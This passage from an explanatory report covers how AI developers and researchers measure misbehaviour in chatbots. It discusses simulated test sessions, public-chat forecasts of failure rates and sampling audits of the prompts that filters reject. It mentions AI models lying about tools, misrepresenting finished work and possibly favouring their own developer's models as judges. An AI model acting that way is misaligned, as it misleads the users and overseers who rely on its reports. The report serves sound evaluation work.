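A similar problem affects their simulation of coding work. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so GPT-5.4 simulated the results of the model's commands, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past results. A checker also based on GPT-5.4 then compared simulated sessions with real ones, and mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. That is a good result, but a checker from another model family, or an experienced engineer, might detect oddities in the simulations that GPT-5.4 misses.

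### Repeating the test on public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the pool for *EUDAIMONIA*. Sheahan and Carroll chose about 100,000 of these conversations at random, had five OpenAI models write new final responses, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the responses on 19 categories.

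The resulting rates correlated at 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones but not to measure small changes. Williams and colleagues ran a version of the test on three of the models, in which WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% of the sample the user sent only a greeting. The pool contained hardly any cases of tool use or longer tasks, so filtering did not cause the shortage.

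Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking decided whether each response contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge might be "marking its own homework" and favour OpenAI's models. As a check, they repeated the grading with o3, an older OpenAI model. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order.

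This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, but it is weak evidence about bias towards OpenAI, because the two judges may share that bias. Suppose both miss a third of the failures by OpenAI's models and none of the failures by other models. An OpenAI model that fails 6% of the time would be recorded as failing 4% of the time and rank ahead of a rival at 5%, whichever judge did the grading. Using a judge from another company would test for this bias better. The swap also applied only to this ranking, so the forecasts of misbehaviour rates still depend on GPT-5 Thinking alone.

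A comparison with Petri offers stronger support because Anthropic built that tool and its scenarios are entirely synthetic. Both methods ranked the same 11 models, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination and poor instruction-following. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence about the rare, dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find.

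### Why developers still select prompts

Uniform samples usually miss rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Examples accumulate slowly even for known problems. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so an engineer who wanted 500 examples would need about 13.5 million random conversations. A selected set can supply those examples much faster.

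Selected or invented tests can also cover situations that haven't happened yet. If a new model can make payments, old conversations won't show how it handles a fraudulent invoice, so Williams and colleagues recommend keeping other tests. They also suggest sampling likely failures more heavily and then correcting for the extra weight.

Anthropic defends its own selected scenarios on different grounds, saying that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. That is a sensible limit, but comparisons on selected prompts can fail too. In OpenAI's results, Challenging Prompts gave the wrong direction, or none, for 11 of the 27 changes.

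In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the system card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results favor GPT-6 Astra, but a failure that occurs on average once in 54,000 tasks would have about a 37% chance of not appearing in a simulation of that size.

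## Human audits of rejected examples and corrections based on them

Dataset builders can estimate how many cases a filter missed by having people read a random sample of the rejected set. If they also run the target model on the missed cases in that sample, they can correct the measured failure rate. Lawyers have for years sampled rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

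### The elusion test

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers search them with keywords, or with software that learns from the lawyers' own decisions, and set the rest aside. The other side naturally wonders what is in the discarded pile. An elusion test gives an estimate:

1. Draw a random sample of the rejected items.
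2. Have people label each one as relevant or not.
3. Divide the number of relevant items by the sample size. The result estimates the elusion rate, the share of the rejected set that belonged in the kept set.
4. Multiply the elusion rate by the size of the rejected set to estimate the number of misses.
5. Divide the number of relevant items kept by that number plus the misses to estimate recall.

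In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required such a test in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword. Mallinckrodt objected that sampling the discarded documents would be expensive but offered no evidence of the cost. The judge ruled that the test was a reasonable check on a keyword search, just as it was on software.

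An elusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common relevant items are. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, warns that the same low rate can be a good sign in one case and a reason to change the search in another. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives an extreme example in which 1% of a collection is relevant, so a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%.

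### Testing the company's filter

The company's filter kept 800 harmful prompts but missed another 200, which were among the 9,000 prompts it rejected. It therefore correctly rejected 97.8% of those 9,000, although its recall was only 80%.

The company doesn't know about the 200. Suppose its staff read 300 rejects at random and find 7 harmful prompts. The estimated elusion rate is 2.3%, which implies 210 misses and a recall of 79%. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1.1% to 4.7%, which implies about 100 to 430 misses and a recall of 89% to 65%.

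Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. The table assumes that the staff find about the expected number of harmful prompts and spend thirty seconds on each reject.

| Rejects read | Reading time | Harmful prompts found | Elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 7 | 1.1% to 4.7% | 65% to 89% |
| 1,200 | 10 hours | 27 | 1.6% to 3.3% | 73% to 85% |
| 2,400 | 20 hours | 53 | 1.7% to 2.9% | 76% to 84% |

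If the staff read 300 random rejects and find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the number of misses among all the rejects. When none of n random items has some property, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of the whole set has it. Here that is 1% of 9,000, or about 90 misses, so recall is at least about 90%.

The same sample of rejected items can show that recall is high or leave it uncertain, depending on how many relevant items the filter kept. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an ACEDS article by the e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah, describes two searches that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains 5 relevant ones, which suggests that the search missed 400 to 3,000. Recall is between 91% and 99% for the search that found 30,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 57% for the one that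 found only 4,000.

This is a serious problem for tests drawn from huge pools. *EUDAIMONIA* took 1,047 candidates from about 1.44 million conversations. If people read 1,600 of the rejected conversations and found no misses, up to 0.23% of the rejects could still be misses by Grossman and Cormack's calculation, which is slightly more cautious than the rule of three. That is about 3,300 conversations, so recall could be as low as 24%. To show that recall was at least 80%, people would have to read about 16,500 rejects without finding a miss, which would take nearly 140 hours.

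One shortcut lawyers have considered is to approve a search only if a small sample of rejects contains no relevant documents. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) shows that this test usually fails searches that are good enough. For the company, a clean sample of about 110 rejects would rule out a recall below 70%, but its filter, with 80% recall, would produce such a sample only about 9% of the time. The company also couldn't keep drawing new samples until one passed, because a bad filter would eventually pass too.

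Dimm's alternative samples the whole pool and stops early when the answer is clear. To test whether recall is above or below 75%, people read random candidates until they have found 25 relevant ones. The filter passes if it kept at least 24 of those and fails if it kept 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue until they have found 50 relevant ones, then 100, 200 and finally 400, with closer limits each time. In the company's pool, where one prompt in ten is harmful, testing a filter with 95% recall would take about 340 readings on average, and testing one with 80% recall would take about 1,800. Estimating recall to within 5 points by the usual method takes about 4,000. These numbers grow as harmful prompts get rarer, and would be a hundred times as large if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

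### Why an elusion test can overstate recall

In many legal searches, software picks out likely relevant documents and human reviewers then discard some of them, occasionally by mistake. An elusion test that samples only documents the software rejected can't detect those mistakes. It also relies on the assumption that everything the reviewers kept was relevant.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several disputes of this kind.

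| | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers kept | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Reviewers discarded | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Software rejected | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

An elusion test alone gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest chose those figures as an illustration, but he also cites large gaps in real cases. In a 2024 study, elusion tests overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test found no missed documents, giving an estimate of 100% recall, while an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Part of such a gap may come from honest disagreement between the expert and the reviewers about which documents are relevant.

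Some judges now require parties to sample the full set of documents. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a lawsuit over insulin prices in which a company proposed an elusion test that left out documents its staff had already checked. The judge ordered the company to include them, concerned that the figures would otherwise be "opaque and potentially unreliable."

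Grossman and Cormack's protocol, adapted from an order in an earlier case, draws 400 documents from those the reviewers kept, 400 from those they discarded and 1,600 from those the software rejected. If a keyword search came first, it adds another 1,600 from the documents that didn't match. An expert labels them all in random order without knowing which pile each came from. The protocol then estimates the number of relevant documents in each pile and adds the estimates.

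Dataset builders need the same care. If the company had counted all 1,000 kept prompts as harmful, it would have estimated a recall of 83% instead of 79%. If people discard some of a filter's choices, as they did for *RPC-Bench*, an audit of the filter's rejects won't show whether those people were right. Nor will it reveal mistakes made by simple rules, like those that removed most of the malicious-code prompts before any model voted on them.

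### Correcting the failure rate

The company now runs its chatbot on the 7 harmful prompts that its staff found, and it fails on 3. Because the staff read one reject in 30, each prompt they found stands for about 30 in the rejected set. The estimated failure rate is therefore:

(40 + 30 × 3) / (800 + 30 × 7) = 130 / 1,010 ≈ 13%

This is close to the true rate of 12% and far from the 5% on the kept prompts. The weights are essential, because if the company added the seven prompts to its test without weighting them, the rate would be 43 out of 807, or 5.3%.

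The estimate is rough because it depends on three failures. Finding 3 in a sample of 300 is compatible with about 30 to 260 failures in the whole rejected set, so the true rate could be between roughly 7% and 25%. Even the low end of that range is above the measured rate, and the company learned this from two and a half hours of reading.

The staff need to label the sample only once, but the company has to run every chatbot it compares on the prompts the staff found. Suppose the second chatbot from the earlier example fails on one of the seven prompts. Its estimated failure rate is then (56 + 30) / 1,010, or 8.5%, and it overtakes the first. This order happens to be correct, but seven prompts are too few to establish that reliably.

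The weight of 30 follows from a general rule: divide each item's contribution by its chance of entering the sample. Kept prompts are certain to be in the test, so they count once. A reject with a one-in-thirty chance counts 30 times. The rule gives an unbiased estimate of each total, under three conditions:

- every reject had some chance of selection,
- the builder knows what that chance was, and
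- the people labelled the sample correctly.

### Reading more of the uncertain rejects

Auditors can give some rejects a higher chance of being picked than others. Most filters can produce a score as well as a decision, and rejects that nearly passed are more likely to be misses. Suppose 150 of the company's 200 misses are among the 1,000 rejects that nearly passed, and the other 50 are among the remaining 8,000.

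The staff could read 100 of the near-passes, counting each prompt 10 times, and 200 of the rest, counting each 40 times. If they find 15 harmful prompts in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 15 × 10 + 1 × 40, or 190 misses. Reading these 300 prompts gives about as precise an estimate as reading 540 rejects chosen at random.

Sampling near-passes even more heavily would be a mistake. If the staff read 200 near-passes and only 100 of the rest, each harmful prompt found in the second group would count 80 times, and most of the gain in precision would be lost. If they read only near-passes, no weighting could correct the estimate, because prompts the filter rejected with high confidence would have no chance of selection. The husband's question about location sharing could easily be one of those.

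### Combining model labels with human ones

A second model could label all 9,000 rejects cheaply, but nobody should take its count of misses at face value. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct the model's count:

estimated misses = model's count + size of rejected set × average of (human label − model label) in the sample

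Suppose a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and the second model flags 220 of the 9,000 rejected examples as harmful. People check a random sample of 300 rejected examples and label 7 as harmful, while the model flagged 8 of the same 300. The estimated number of harmful examples among the rejects is then 220 + 9,000 × (7 − 8) / 300, or 190.

The estimate is right on average even if the model is inaccurate, because the human sample measures the model's errors and the formula subtracts them. A more accurate model makes the estimate more precise. If 170 of the model's 220 flags are right, its labels differ from people's on 80 rejects (50 false alarms and 30 misses), and the estimate is about as precise as one from 730 human labels. If the model flags 300 rejects and only 140 are right, its labels differ from people's on 220, and the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring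 the model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a refinement called PPI++ reduces this problem by adjusting how much the predictions count.

Shared errors therefore do less harm here than in the uses of models described earlier. If the second model makes the same errors as the filter, it will also miss the husband's question, but people will still find such prompts at the usual rate in the random sample. The company's estimate will be less precise but still unbiased.

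Models aren't always accurate enough to save much human work. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which of two chatbot responses people preferred in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper therefore trains a classifier to identify the comparisons where the model is likely to agree with people.

An audit can also break the method's assumptions. Most versions require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the labels collected so far. If the staff find a harmful prompt about tracking a partner and then look for similar ones, the ordinary formula no longer applies, although newer versions allow some kinds of adaptive sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests a related way of combining human and model checks. It assumes a representative sample and a model that behaves consistently, and says it doesn't fully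 account for mistakes in the human labels. Those labels matter most in safety work, where *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) still treats expert ratings as the standard, although it offers a way to calculate how many human labels a study needs.

### Three published audits

Some researchers have published audits of the examples their models rejected, and the results look different after accounting for the size of the rejected set.

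***RARE***, the document-search benchmark, emphasises that its two filters kept only 20 flawed items, or 4.2% of the 480 that people checked. But half of those 480 were rejects, so the flawed share of the 240 kept items was 8.3%. The two filters' elusion rates, meaning the share of sampled rejects that were valid, are more striking, at 43% and 49%.

The paper reports a "recall" of 90% and 84% for the two filters, meaning the share of flawed items they caught. People checked equal numbers of kept and rejected items regardless of the real proportions, so calculating the recall of valid items requires knowing how much each filter rejected. For the first filter, 112 of the 120 kept items checked were valid. Its recall of valid items would be about 69% if it rejected as many items as it kept, and about 35% if it rejected four times as many.

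*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful audit of the three, although it is a review of how waste heat warms cities, not a test for models. The researchers used Claude Opus to screen 3,035 papers for the review, and 2,343 remained rejected after a second screening. They sampled 90 papers that the model had rejected with high confidence and 60 with medium confidence.

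None of the 90 papers was relevant, which put the miss rate in that group below about 4%. If the group had 2,000 papers, a 4% miss rate would still mean 80 relevant papers missed, compared with 577 in the final collection.

Nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejects looked promising, but after reading them in full, the researchers confirmed none as relevant. The nine still prompted them to check all the remaining medium-confidence rejects, where they found 12 papers that belonged in the review.

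In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts for security problems with OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. They kept a post only if two models both flagged it. That left 1,218 posts, and people judged 162 of them relevant.

To check for misses, the researchers drew a balanced sample of 200 posts for each model and another for the combined filter. They found no misses, so each filter had a measured recall of 100%. But each sample included only 100 rejected posts. The combined filter had rejected about 24,000, so by the rule of three it could have missed up to 720. Each sampled reject represented about 240 rejected posts, so a single miss would have cut the estimated recall from 100% to about 40%.

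Akhond and colleagues also read 200 random posts that both models had rejected, and again found no misses. That lowers the upper limit to about 360 misses, still more than twice the 162 relevant posts they found, so recall could be as low as 31%. To show that recall was at least 80%, they would have had to read about 1,800 rejects without finding a miss. This larger sample also left out posts that only one model had flagged, which the agreement rule discarded too and where misses are most likely.

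The audit was too small to show whether the filter worked. The low precision suggests that both models followed the researchers' instruction to flag anything that might be relevant.

### Mistakes by the people who label

When misses are rare, a few labelling mistakes can change the estimated recall substantially. If the company's staff overlook 3 of the 7 harmful prompts in their sample, the estimate falls from 210 misses to 120, and recall appears to be 87%. If they find all 7 but also mislabel 1% of the benign prompts as harmful, they report 10 finds, and recall appears to be 73%. A colleague can catch the mislabelled benign prompts by rechecking those 10 in a few minutes, but finding the overlooked harmful prompts means reading the whole sample again.

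People are especially likely to overlook a miss if they can see that a model has already called the prompt harmless. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers evaluated models against these labels, F1 scores for some categories were as much as 0.56 higher than with unassisted labels.

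An audit with visible suggestions would have the same problem. Each time a reader accepts the filter's verdict on a prompt it missed, the measured recall goes up. Li and colleagues showed reviewers the model's decisions on the less certain cases they were settling, to focus their attention. This makes sense for sorting papers quickly, but it would be a poor way to measure the model's errors.

Hiding the label isn't enough if people know that they are reading rejects. Grossman and Cormack cite several experiments in which knowing where a document came from, or even the order of the documents, influenced people's judgements. Dimm adds that when almost everything in a sample is irrelevant, readers may mark borderline cases irrelevant too, and in a sample of rejects all such mistakes push the result in the same direction. The company should therefore mix its 300 rejects with some kept prompts,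 shuffle them and remove anything that shows which is which.

According to Grossman and Cormack, two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. They suggest having two independent teams label the sample, then measuring both the filter and the second team against the first team's labels. If the filter does as well as the second team, it is about as good as human reading. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

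### Cases that a sample won't find

Suppose only five of the 9,000 rejects would expose a particular dangerous failure. A random sample of 300 would have about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the staff would have to read about 4,060 rejects, nearly half of the set.

Deliberate searching works better for cases like these. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching the rejects for types of document that the filter may have missed, and they consider a search deficient if it leaves out a whole class of important documents, regardless of its recall. The company could search its rejects for terms such as "location", "tracking" and "without her knowing". Any examples it finds this way are useful for testing, but they can't go into the estimate with a weight of 30 because they weren't sampled at random.

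Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, is less concerned about misses, concluding that a legal search can miss many documents without missing any information that matters. He took 1,676 social media posts containing subtle insults to minorities, sorted them into 100 topics by their vocabulary, and trained software to find them. The software found about 81% of the posts, and these covered all 100 topics, so the 318 it missed added no new ones.

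That argument is reasonable if the aim is to learn the facts of a case, but a failure rate depends on how hard the prompts are as well as their topics. The kept set may contain many prompts about tracking a partner, all of them openly threatening. The husband's polite version adds no new topic, but the chatbot still fails on it.

An audit of rejects cannot find cases that never entered the pool. *EUDAIMONIA* started from English conversations only, so even a perfect audit of its filters would miss unhealthy attachment in Hindi conversations. Li and colleagues suspected that their database search had missed older papers, which often used other terms for waste heat, so they checked the references of the papers they had already selected. This added 47 papers, more than the 37 they recovered by rechecking the model's rejects.

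### What a dataset paper should report

Under Grossman and Cormack's protocol, the party that ran the search gives the other side the recall estimate and a table of every sampled document, with its pile and the expert's label. It also hands over any relevant, non-privileged documents the search had missed. A dataset paper could publish much the same information in half a page. For the company's test, that half page might look like this.

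| What to report | The company's figures |
|---|---|
| Source of the pool, and what it leaves out | 10,000 prompts from its own chat records, English only |
| Items dropped at each stage, including by simple rules and by people | The filter rejected 9,000, and reviewers removed 200 of the 1,000 it kept |
| The filter's model, prompt and threshold, and any relation to the models tested | An earlier version of the tested chatbot |
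| How the audit sample was drawn | 300 of the 9,000 rejects, at random, so each counts 30 times |
| Who labelled it, by what definition, and what they could see | Two staff members, using the test's written definition of harm, with kept prompts mixed in and no model labels |
| Misses found, and recall with its range | 7 misses, recall 79% (65% to 89%) |
| The target model's failures on the misses | 3 of 7 |
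| Failure rate before and after correction | 5% before, 13% after (roughly 7% to 25%) |

The company should also release the seven missed prompts with their weights, unless they are too sensitive to publish, so other developers can test their own models on them. If it reviewed the 200 prompts that people removed, it should report that check separately. If it found no misses, it should still report how many rejects it read and the largest number of misses that could remain, because "no misses found" can mean a recall of at least 90% in one project and as low as 31% in another.
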